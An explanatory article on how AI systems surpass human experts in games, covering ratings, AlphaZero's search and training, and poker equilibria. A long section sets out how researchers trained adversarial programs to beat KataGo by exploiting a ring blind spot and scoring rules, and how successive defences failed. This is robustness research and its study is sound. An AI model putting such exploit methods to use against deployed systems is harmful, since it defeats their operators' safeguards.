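# Where AI already outperforms human experts: games, grid control, securities trading and pattern analysis

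## What it means for a machine to outperform experts

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, superhuman performance means better results than the best human experts achieve on a stated task under stated conditions. Computer programs reached that level at draughts in 1994, at chess in 1997, and at Go and two-player no-limit poker by 2017. Outside games, automatic devices correct disturbances on the power grid before an operator could read the alarm, trading programs buy and sell shares in less time than a blink, and trained programs look for disease in medical scans and for fraud in card payments. People call all of these superhuman, but a chess program that finds better moves than the world champion has a different kind of advantage from a switch that acts faster than a person could, and the evidence for the two also differs.

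A machine can outperform experts at one task without being superintelligent. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reserves the term "superintelligence" for systems that surpass people at virtually every task. This excludes single-task systems such as AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Superhuman play also need not be perfect. Researchers solved draughts in 2007, meaning they computed a way of playing from the opening position that cannot lose. Nobody has done this for chess or Go, so a program can be stronger than every living player and still have weaknesses that somebody may find.

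### Which experts, and under what conditions

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sorts AI systems by the share of skilled adults they outperform. A system at the 50th percentile is "competent", at the 90th "expert" and at the 99th "exceptional"; only one that outperforms everybody is "superhuman". The comparison includes only people who have the skill, so a program that writes English is compared with adults who are literate and fluent in English. The paper places AlphaGo and Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, at the 99th percentile, and ranks the later programs Stockfish and AlphaZero as superhuman. The placements are approximate and Deep Blue's is debatable, but winning one match against a champion is weaker evidence of skill than playing at a level no champion can match.

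The top of such a scale is the hardest part to measure. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that it is difficult to quantify the uncertainty around the maximum of a sample. The best of 20 volunteers will usually be weaker than the best of 20,000, and the 20 scores reveal little about how much weaker. Chess and Go largely avoid this problem because decades of tournaments have identified the best players. Radiologists and grid operators have no comparable rankings. Researchers in those fields compare a machine with the people they manage to recruit, so the expert baseline (those people or their measured results) can vary widely.

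In tests of language understanding, outperforming humans has sometimes meant very little. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten English tasks. The best programs of the time beat the human baseline on six of them, but for most tasks the humans were online pieceworkers, not experts like Kasparov. On one task they earned an average of $3.60 an hour, and on another they answered only 100 questions, about 3% of the number put to the programs. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' abilities in chemistry and biology, requires developers who cite a human baseline to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the developers recruited them.

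Even with able people and a fair test, whether a machine outperforms experts can depend on how the experts' results are combined. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition that the research group Epoch AI held in March 2025 on part of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. About forty strong mathematics students and specialists were invited to compete in eight teams, which had four and a half hours for 23 problems, with internet access but without generative AI. OpenAI's model o4-mini solved 22%, more than the average team's 19% but less than the 35% that the eight teams solved between them. No single team got beyond about 26%. Neither the average nor the pooled score is quite right as a baseline, because pooling gives people eight attempts to the model's one, while averaging penalises teams for gaps in their membership, and none of the eight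 had a specialist in every field. Epoch AI settled on 20 to 30% as the human level on these problems, and thought it very possible that people would have done much better with more time. Models have since scored far higher than any of these figures, but anyone who compares a machine with a team still has to choose between averaging and pooling.

Whether a model outperforms people can depend on how the people view the test material. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models and 153 people on the same questions about pictures. Thirteen models outscored the participants when they saw a picture for 80 milliseconds and learned the question only afterwards, but only 6 did when participants read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Even outscoring participants in the second condition doesn't show that a model is superhuman, because they were ordinary recruits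 and could not zoom in on small details. Kang and colleagues also reviewed 101 papers that introduced tests of this sort, and found that 52 gave no human result and only one stated a time limit.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) built a more careful, and more expensive, baseline in *TasteVal*, which measures how well models plan experiments in AI research. They recruited 24 experienced researchers and paid them to read up on their subject beforehand. At least two researchers attempted each of eight tasks, and the best attempt on each task became the baseline. People and models had the same computing time, the same 120-hour limit, and the same AI agent to write and run their code. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the baseline, meaning that it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37,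 so the lead is fairly secure but its size is uncertain. The comparison is with the best of about three researchers per task, and the result depends on the measure used. The leading models' performance relative to the experts has doubled about every three months since December 2025 when measured by computing time, but only every 14.6 months since 2023 when measured by final score alone.

A fair comparison also depends on the tools the human has. Morris and colleagues argue, for example, that a self-driving car should be compared with a person driving with modern safety aids, because such a driver is the realistic alternative to the machine.

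### Matches, ratings, trials, profits and simulations

A match against a leading player is the clearest test of whether a machine outperforms experts, because both sides follow the same rules and nobody has to judge who did better. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) contrasts this with classification, the sorting of items such as texts or images into categories, where people often write the answer key. If the key is wrong, a program that gives the right answer loses a mark, so the test cannot directly show that the program is better than the people who wrote the key. To show that, researchers need an independent check, such as a biopsy to confirm the reading of a scan, or a statistical correction for human error.

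Matches are short, however, and chance decides some of them. Ratings draw on many games. The best-known system comes from Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, and it converts the gap between two ratings into a forecast:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's, and a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For equally rated players, d is 0 and the expected score is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. A lead of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), about 91%, and a lead of 800 points gives 1/(1 + 0.01), about 99%. After each game, the rating changes by a fixed factor times the difference between the actual and the expected score. For top chess players the factor is 10, so a favourite with a 400-point lead gains 0.9 points for a win and drops 9.1 for a loss.

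By the same formula, a player who is 100 points ahead expects to score 64%. If no game ends in a draw, the weaker player still wins a five-game match about one time in four. With a gap of 400 points, that happens less than one time in a hundred. A narrow win over a champion in a short match is therefore much weaker evidence of superiority than a rout.

Ratings have their own limits. An expected score of 91% could mean 91 wins and 9 losses in a hundred games, or 82 wins, 18 draws and no losses. Ratings are also meaningful only within the group of players whose games produced them. Chess programs mostly play other programs, so one cannot directly compare their ratings with Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2882, the highest any person has reached. And a rating averages over the opponents a program has met, so it is a poor guide to how the program will do against someone who has studied it for a specific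 flaw.

The strongest evidence in medicine is the randomised trial, in which chance decides whether a patient's care involves the machine or is the usual care. Any difference in outcomes then comes from the machine, the way staff used it, or luck. Many of these trials compare doctors who have a program with doctors who do not. That comparison suits a hospital deciding whether to buy the program, but it doesn't show whether the program alone would beat the doctors. Trials are also slow, and the developer may have replaced the tested version by the time the results are published.

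Trading performance is measured by profit made under real market conditions, and years of profit are hard to dismiss. A shorter run can come from luck, from risks that have not yet caused losses, or from placing orders faster than competitors, which is an achievement but not evidence of good judgment. Outsiders also see a skewed record, because failed funds close and successful firms keep their methods secret.

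Researchers can't black out a region to test a program, so research on power grids relies heavily on simulation. A simulator can put a program and a human operator through the same storm a thousand times, and can include faults that occur once in decades. The results apply to a real grid only to the extent that the simulated one behaves like it, and a program can learn to rely on quirks that exist only in the simulator. Researchers may also be tempted to compare programs only with each other, which ranks the programs but doesn't show how they compare with experts.

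A system that scores well under any of these headings may perform worse in ordinary use. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2, an early image generator, as "expert" for the pictures it could produce, but thought it perhaps only "competent" in practice, because most users could not write the instructions that produced its best results. Burnell and colleagues insist that a system meant for a particular job needs testing in that job, whatever its results elsewhere.

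### Four kinds of advantage

*Where AI Provides Value* (2025), by the security specialist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders, identifies four advantages a machine can have over a person: speed, scale, scope and sophistication. Speed matters when a person could do the work but not in time. A skilled retoucher can sharpen a blurred image, but not every frame of a video as it plays. Scale means doing a task in millions of places at once, as advertising programs do when they price the slots on web pages thousands of times a second. Scope means covering a wide range of tasks. A specialist may write better verse or code than a chatbot, but no one person covers everything it does. Sophistication is the ability to weigh more interacting factors than a human mind can hold. Schneier and Sanders put chess programs and AlphaFold2 in this category.

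Only sophistication means better judgment on the task itself. The other advantages can still be enough to displace a person, since a machine that is good but not better than an expert is often sufficient if it is very fast. Schneier on Security (2024), in an earlier and shorter post, notes that computers win at chess and Go through more sophisticated strategies, while AIs that trade stocks cause trouble because they are faster than people, not because they are better at trading.

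The categories overlap. Deep Blue's speed let it look a dozen or more moves ahead and so choose better moves. A rough way to tell the categories apart is to give the human more time. If the gap closes, the machine's advantage was mostly speed. The test doesn't work for high-frequency trading, where the price moves before a person can use the extra time, and which Schneier and Sanders regard as a different kind of trading altogether. Burnell and colleagues measure speed separately, partly because it depends on hardware and network connections as well as on how a system solves the problem.

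### Written rules and learned behaviour

Some of the fastest machinery is fixed-rule automation, which follows instructions that people wrote and does not learn. For example, a relay opens a circuit when the current passes a set limit, and a trading program sells a share when its price falls below a set level. Engineers can read the rules and work out what the system will do, but it goes wrong in situations that the people who wrote the rules did not foresee.

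A learned system gets its behaviour from data or from its own experience. Many are neural networks, which are layers of simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on a result. AlphaFold2 has 93 million of these weights. During training, the network produces an answer for an example, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. The training procedure then measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After a great many corrections, the network can often give good answers on examples that were not in its training data. In reinforcement learning, the program is not given the right answers. It tries actions and receives a numerical reward, such as 1 for a won game and 0 for a lost one, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Game programs can gather this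 experience by playing against copies of themselves. No one writes the resulting rule, and it is hard to read from the weights, so a learned system's failures are harder to predict than those of a relay. Many systems combine hand-written and learned parts, for instance a hand-written procedure for looking ahead and a trained network that evaluates the positions it reaches.

Views on whether fixed-rule programs count as AI have shifted over time. Chess was once a standard example of a task that requires intelligence, but after Deep Blue won, critics called its method brute force. This is an example of the AI effect, which Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, described: people stop treating a problem as evidence of intelligence once a program solves it. The same thing happened with machine reading of printed text. The effect has at least two causes. People find a method less mysterious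 once they understand it, and they call a widely used tool by what it does instead of calling it AI. Some philosophers reply that the reclassification is often correct. Deep Blue supports their view, because it showed that champion-level chess requires less general intelligence than many people had supposed.

The boundary between AI and other software now matters in law. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain which programs fall under the European Union's AI Act. According to a summary in the National Law Review, they exclude chess programs that rely solely on minimax, a method of looking ahead that assumes each side will choose its best move. Such a program could therefore beat every living grandmaster and still not count as an AI system under EU law. Morris and colleagues set a lower threshold, which excludes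 calculators but counts simple rule-based programs as the lowest level of AI.

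## Chess and Go: search, self-play and the defeats that remain possible

In chess and Go, both players see the whole board and chance plays no part, so a program can work out which position any sequence of moves leads to. There are far too many sequences to follow to the end of the game, so the program has to both choose which moves to examine and judge the unfinished positions where it stops. Deep Blue did both with hand-written rules and very fast hardware. Later programs learned to do both from their own games and play much better, but the strongest Go programs misjudge one kind of position so badly that amateurs can beat them by setting it up.

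### Deep Blue's search

Deep Blue chose its moves by minimax. A minimax program scores each position at the edge of its search and works backwards, taking the highest score where it is to move and the lowest where its opponent is. Suppose move A allows replies leading to positions worth +3 and −2, while move B allows replies leading to +1 and 0. Move A could lead to the best position, but a competent opponent would choose the −2 reply. Move B guarantees at least 0, so the program plays B.

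A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead, three for each side, means examining about 1.8 billion positions. Alpha–beta pruning avoids most of that work without changing the result. For example, the program may have already calculated that move B guarantees a score of 0. If it then finds that the opponent can answer move A with a reply worth −2, it can stop examining A, because A cannot be better than B. If the program examines the best moves first, it needs only about 86,000 of the 1.8 billion positions.

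IBM's Deep Blue used 480 purpose-built chess chips to examine up to 200 million positions a second. It scored each position by combining roughly 8,000 features, such as king safety, which IBM's engineers weighted with help from grandmasters. Kasparov beat an earlier version 4–2 in February 1996. Deep Blue won the May 1997 rematch 3½–2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws, and IBM never played a third match. A 2006 match was clearer evidence that machines had passed the best players. Vladimir Kramnik, the reigning world champion, lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz, a commercial program running on an ordinary computer, and did not win a game.

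### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Deep Blue's method did not carry over to Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections of a grid. The stones never move, but a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying the last empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A typical position has around 250 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead means examining some 240 trillion positions. Positions are also harder to judge than in chess, where counting the pieces is a decent guide. Nobody managed to write rules that let a program reliably judge who was ahead in the middle of a game.

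DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, used neural networks instead. A policy network gives each legal move in a position a probability, so the search can concentrate on a few promising moves. A value network estimates who will win from that position. DeepMind trained AlphaGo's policy network on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, then improved it through self-play and used the resulting games to train the value network. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 and Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0 in May 2017. Lee won the fourth game, in which he played a 78th move that AlphaGo's policy network had rated very improbable. AlphaGo followed it with a string of poor moves and resigned.

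The next version, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and learned only from self-play, without any human games. It won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. AlphaZero then applied the same method to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. After nine hours of chess training on several thousand of Google's AI chips, it played 1,000 games against Stockfish, the leading chess program, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing 839. An earlier 100-game match, in which AlphaZero won 28 games and lost none, had prompted complaints that Stockfish was playing under unfavourable settings. The longer match used normal tournament time limits.

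AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish. Its advantage therefore came from choosing and judging positions better.

### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero has one network with two outputs, one for the policy and one for the value. Its search, called Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each pass starts at the current position and walks down the tree, at every step taking the move with the highest total of

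Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

- Q is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through this move so far. It runs from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win) for the player whose turn it is.
- P is the probability that the policy output gave the move before any search.
- N is the number of passes that have gone on from this position, and n is the number of those that took this particular move. Programmers call a pass a visit.
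- c is a constant that the programmers choose. A larger c sends more visits to moves that the search has rarely tried.

Q is higher for moves that have worked well. The rest of the formula is higher for moves that the policy output rates highly and the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as n grows. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) gives a fuller version that also covers moves the search has not yet tried, which have no average. KataGo, the Go program studied in the paper, assigns such a move the average of the position in which it would be played, minus an amount that grows as the search tries more of the alternatives.

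Suppose there are three legal moves, the search has made 100 visits, and c is 1. Then √N is 10.

| Move | P | n | Q | c · P · √N / (1 + n) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 79 | 0.10 | 6 / 80 = 0.075 | 0.175 |
| B | 0.30 | 19 | 0.05 | 3 / 20 = 0.150 | 0.200 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | −0.20 | 1 / 3 = 0.333 | 0.133 |

The next visit goes to move B, which has the highest total, even though move A has the best average. The opponent plays after B, so the search applies the same formula from the opponent's side. It continues this way until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The network then evaluates that position once, and the program includes the result in the average of every move on the path to it.

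If the new position is worth +0.45 to the player choosing between A, B and C, B's average rises from 0.05 to 0.07 ((19 × 0.05 + 0.45) / 20 = 0.07). B's total becomes 0.214, still the highest, so the search tries B again. If the new position is worth −0.55, B's average drops to 0.02 and its total to 0.164, so the search tries A next. The search therefore visits promising moves more often, but a few bad results are enough to make it switch to another move.

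When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits. During training it instead picks moves at random, with probabilities proportional to n^(1/τ), where n is a move's visit count and τ is a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 1 and with the visits in the table, it would play A 79% of the time, B 19% and C 2%. At ½ the figures would be about 94.5%, 5.5% and less than 0.1%. Without some randomness in training, the program would play much the same games over and over.

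These games are also the training data. For every position, the program stores the share of visits that each move received and, once the game is over, the result. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ (n/N) · ln P

where z is the result of the game (+1, 0 or −1), v is the network's estimate for the position, and the sum runs over all legal moves. The first part is smallest when the estimate matches the result. If v was 0.10 and the player went on to lose, the error is (−1 − 0.10)² = 1.21, and training pushes the estimate down. The second part is smallest when the policy's probabilities match the shares of visits. In the example, training would raise P for move A from 0.60 towards 0.79 and lower it for B from 0.30 towards 0.19. The network thus learns to predict at a glance what the search took 100 visits to find out. The next search starts from better guesses, which makes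 the next set of games better to learn from.

The network learns only from positions that come up when the program plays itself. If neither side ever builds a certain shape, training does not correct errors in how the network evaluates it.

### The strongest programs today

Stockfish now combines Deep Blue's approach with AlphaZero's. It still uses alpha–beta pruning, but since 2020 it has used a small neural network to evaluate positions. For Stockfish 19, released in 2026, the developers trained that network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by Leela, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. Stockfish 18 can examine more than 500 million positions a second on the best hardware, and the developers describe it as stronger than any human even on old or cheap machines. Version 19 gains up to 44 rating points on version 18, and a 44-point lead corresponds to an expected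 score of about 56%.

The developers' comparison with humans is easy to believe. Recent versions of Stockfish are rated above 3600 on engine rating lists, while Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was 2882. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but even if Stockfish's rating were 300 points too high, its expected score against Carlsen at his best would be more than 90%.

Wang and colleagues write that the open-source Go program ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. KataGo, which the programmer David Wu published in 2019, is stronger, and many professionals use it to analyse their games.

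In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo by two games to one under conditions that favoured him. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, reports that Shin began with a two-stone handicap, a head start worth about 17 points. He had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds for each move and could not compute during his turns. Shin lost the first game heavily and won the second by 4½ points. *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, reports that he won the third by 11½ points, having started that game with a 99% chance of winning.

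The 99% figure presumably applies to a game between two equally strong programs, one of which has the head start. In three games against Shin, KataGo made up the whole deficit once and most of it another time. The match therefore suggests that the best human is about two stones weaker than KataGo at 20 seconds a move. The gap is perhaps smaller than many people expected, but it gives no reason to think that Shin would win an even match. Shin's approach also fits this reading. According to 羊城晚报, strong players facing an AI try to avoid fights because that is where they lose their head start.

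PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* (2026) wrongly called Shin the first human to defeat KataGo. A few years earlier, Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert far below Shin's level, had beaten KataGo repeatedly without a head start. Pelrine had also beaten a KataGo program on a public server after giving it a nine-stone head start. Pelrine won these games by copying a trick from a program that plays Go badly.

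### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

That program came from Wang and colleagues, including Pelrine, who first published their results in 2022. They trained programs solely to beat one fixed copy of KataGo, which they call the victim, rather than to be better Go players overall.

The training resembles AlphaZero's, with two changes. First, the attacker plays against the victim instead of itself, and learns only from its own moves. Second, when the attacker's search reaches a position where the victim is to move, it uses the victim's network to predict the move. The researchers could run that network on any position but could not inspect its weights. An untrained attacker would lose every game and learn very little, so they started it against early, weak versions of KataGo. As it began to win, they moved it up to stronger versions, and then to versions with more search.

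Their first attacker exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass in turn. The attacker secured one corner and scattered stones around the rest of the board, in areas that any human would count as KataGo's. KataGo passed, the attacker passed too, and under the scoring rules used, the scattered stones cancelled KataGo's claim to those areas. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training that used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's own. People objected that this was a technicality of scoring. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under the same rules and was configured to use them. Still, the trick has little to do with playing Go. After they added a rule that forbids KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

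They then trained a new attacker against the patched program, and its results are much harder to dismiss. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits a move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues judge KataGo much stronger than any human. Training the attacker took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one V100, a data-centre chip, or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

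The attacker gets KataGo to build a large group in a closed loop, usually around a small group of the attacker's stones, while the attacker's other stones surround the loop from outside. Go players would see the danger, because the loop is running out of adjacent empty points, and the attacker captures the whole loop by filling the last one. KataGo's network rates the loop as safe, so KataGo plays elsewhere. Its estimate of its winning chances stays above 99% for most of the game and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

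Looking further ahead only partly protects KataGo. With a million visits a move it still lost 82% of 50 games, and with ten million it lost 72%. Ten million visits take over an hour a move even on a good home computer. Deeper search probably helps so little because it relies on the same network to judge the positions it reaches. If the network misjudges the ring in all of them, examining more positions mostly repeats the mistake until the search reaches the capture itself.

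Wang and colleagues also looked for the error inside the network. They compared its internal activity on a board with a closed ring and on an almost identical board where a single stone broke the ring. The activity differed mainly in a few channels of the 26th layer. Later training on such positions changed the same channels. These results roughly locate the error but do not explain what the network computes there.

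The attacker is a poor player that loses to human amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. This makes it hard to rate, because ratings are based on the assumption that whoever beats a strong player is probably strong too. Its losses to amateurs also show that it beats KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness, not by playing better in general.

Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. The attacker loses to amateurs, so it would be expected to win no games against either. People have used the attack far more successfully. Pelrine studied records of the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. In one of those wins, Pelrine gave the program a nine-stone handicap, with which a human professional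 would be practically certain to beat any opponent. Other players have since used the ring attack on several more programs, including Tencent's FineArt, whose code is not public.

### Defences that a new attacker defeats

An amateur can learn to avoid the ring trap in minutes. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of removing KataGo's weakness to it. They played each defended program against the known attacker, and then against new attackers trained to beat it.

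Wu had already begun to add ring positions to KataGo's training in December 2022. At first, 0.08% of its self-play games started from a position in which the attack was under way, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo soon became nearly immune to the original attacker. But Wang and colleagues gave their attacker about 50% more training, and it then won 47% of games against a version from May 2023. Tseng and colleagues trained it further and beat the version from December 2023, which had trained on ring positions more than twice as much as the May version. They also found an attack that does not use a ring. In this attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing, which brings one of the attacker's groups back to life. Wu added examples of the new attacks to the training data, but another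 attacker beat the version from May 2024.

Tseng and colleagues then automated this contest. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. During KataGo's training, 18% of its games were against the attacker and the rest were against itself. By the end, KataGo beat every attacker from the first eight rounds, usually in more than 95% of games. The ninth attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A separate attacker, not used in the nine rounds, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

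The remaining defence tests an explanation for the error. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs probably all used convolutional networks, which analyse the board by combining information from small neighbouring patches. Wu suggested that such a network may learn a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails when the group is large. A transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, can relate any two points on the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play. With deep search, it reached about the level of top professionals, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original ring attacker, which had not trained against the transformer, beat it in 2.5% of games. After further training against the transformer, the attacker won 78%.

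| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, some training on ring positions | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more such training | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
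| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer program | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help when KataGo searched more positions. The win rate of the attack on the December 2023 version drops from 65% to 27% when KataGo searches 65,536 positions, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, where several of the researchers work. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits rarely won at 4,096, whereas the original attacker did not weaken in this way against the undefended KataGo. But KataGo can outplay any human with well under 512 visits. New attackers also took little computing to train. The one that induced KataGo to give away stones took 6% as much as its victim's training, and the separate attacker took less than 5%. Within the nine rounds,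 however, the attack phases used 18 times as much computing as the defence phases, so blocking a known attack takes much less computing than finding enough different attacks to train against.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a better result for a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. The original attacker played 30 games from each of 24 openings in which a ring had already formed. It won 70% of games against a purely convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one. The mixed network was also better at judging whether the ring would survive. These results show an improvement in how the network evaluates the board, but Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against it. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also looked nearly safe, with an attack win rate of 2.5%, until they trained a new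 attacker against it.

KataGo switched to transformers in the summer of 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, which sells game analysis, reports much stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. Those improvements are in ordinary games, and only new attacks could show whether the ring weakness has gone too. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an undated interview, Wu says Go programs still struggle with circular groups, among other things.

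### Average and worst-case performance

Ratings and match results measure a program's average-case performance, its score across the opponents it actually meets. Its worst-case performance, its score against the most difficult possible opponent, can be much lower. Suppose a program wins 99.9% of its games against ordinary opponents but only 3% against one particular attacker, which it meets in one game out of 10,000. Its average still rounds to 99.9%, but its worst case is 3% or lower, because an even better attacker may exist.

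An idealised version of self-play provably converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real programs fall far short of that. Tseng and colleagues found the same weakness in a transformer and now suspect that self-play itself is the cause. A program that plays only against itself may rarely explore the positions it misjudges, because its opponent has the same blind spots. The team has not tested this directly, and a much larger transformer might do better.

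*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post that appeared after the first attacks, argues that a program should not be called "superhuman" if strong human players can beat it. Under the definition used here, whether a program is superhuman depends on the stated conditions. KataGo is superhuman against people who play normal Go, including Shin, but not against people who know the ring attack. The post also discusses whether KataGo has one or two bugs that extra training could remove, or so many that new attackers will always find another. Nine rounds of training did not remove every variation of a single bug, which is evidence for the second, more worrying possibility. The increasing computation needed for attacks at high search settings is some evidence against it.

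A common reply is that the test is unfair. The attacker practised against a frozen copy of KataGo, using computation that would have taken a single V100 chip about six years, and could check at any moment what KataGo would play. No human champion has to face an opponent with these advantages, and one who did might well lose. Ordinary use also seems safe. KataGo was public for about three years, and many professionals used it, before anybody exploited the ring. An opponent is very unlikely to find the attack by accident.

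I think the reply is right about accidents and wrong about deliberate attacks.

People can exploit the weakness without access to a copy of the program, although finding it took long access to one. Pelrine needed only game records to learn the attack, and others then used it on programs that they could not copy or inspect. Access is also easy to get for any program that people can download or buy. Amateurs can beat the attacker without having seen it before, so the ring would not trap a human champion.

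It matters more that the program under attack is a frozen copy. A human who lost a large ring of stones would be wary of rings in the next game, but a released version of KataGo keeps losing to the same attack until somebody retrains it. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the program while an attacker is still probing it, which would remove much of the attacker's advantage, but they did not test any. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and they leave it to others to try the attack on strong programs in other games.

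## Poker, Stratego and video games: hidden information and real time

Games with hidden information, meaning facts that one player knows and another does not, needed different methods from chess. A chess program can judge a move by the position it leads to. In poker, the same bet with the same cards can be good or bad depending on how often the player would also make it with other cards, because the opponent has to guess which hand the player holds. Programs beat top professionals at two-player no-limit poker in 2017, at six-player poker in 2019 and at the board game Stratego in 2025. Video games also run in real time, and people dispute whether the machines won by deciding better or by reacting faster.

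### Why good players bluff at random

Suppose Alice and Bob each put $1 into a pot. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be a winner or a loser, and only she sees it. She can bet $2 or give up the pot. If she bets, Bob can fold, which leaves her the pot, or call by adding $2 of his own, and then the card decides who takes everything. Alice should always bet a winning card. Her average profit per hand depends on what she does with a losing one:

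| Share of losing cards that Alice bets | Profit if Bob always folds | Profit if Bob always calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1.00 |
| Half | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| All | $1.00 | $0 |

Over many hands, Bob can work out Alice's habits. She makes nothing if she never bluffs, because he folds to every bet, or if she always bluffs, because he calls every bet. If she bluffs with half of her losing cards, she makes 50 cents a hand whatever he does. A third of her bets are then bluffs, and a call that risks $2 to win $4 breaks even at that rate. She has to choose which losing cards to bluff with at random, since Bob would soon notice a pattern. For similar reasons, Bob should call half of her bets.

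These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average if the players alternate seats.

Hidden information also prevents a program from analysing one part of a game separately from the rest, as a chess program can with an endgame. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) shows this with a game called Coin Toss. The first player sees how a coin landed and can either sell it or let the second player guess. Selling earns the first player 50 cents if the coin landed heads and costs 50 cents if tails. A wrong guess earns the first player $1, and a right one costs $1.

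The second player should guess heads 25% of the time. Someone holding heads then expects 0.75 × $1 − 0.25 × $1 = $0.50 from letting the other player guess, the same as from selling. Someone holding tails expects to lose $0.50 either way. If the two sale prices are swapped, the second player should guess heads 75% of the time, even though the guessing stage itself is the same. A program that considered only what can happen after the first player declines to sell could not find either percentage.

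### Regret minimisation and poker

Real poker is far too large to solve by hand like this. Two-player limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the bet sizes, has about 10¹³ decision points, and researchers have essentially solved it. The no-limit version has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points.

Poker programs approach an equilibrium through regret minimisation. Each program plays against itself and keeps a running total, called regret, of how much more each available action would have earned than the program's current mixture of actions. In the next round, the program chooses only among actions with positive regret, in proportion to their totals.

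For example, suppose Alice holds a losing card and bluffs half the time, while Bob calls a quarter of her bets. A bluff earns ¾ × $2 − ¼ × $2 = $1 on average and giving up earns nothing, so her mixture earns 50 cents. Her regret is +0.50 for bluffing and −0.50 for giving up, so she always bluffs in the second round. If Bob now calls every bet, each bluff loses $2. Giving up would have saved her $2, so its regret rises by 2 to +1.50, while the regret for bluffing stays at +0.50. In the third round she bluffs with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 1.5), or 25%. Her strategy may keep swinging, but if both players learn this way, their average strategies approach an equilibrium.

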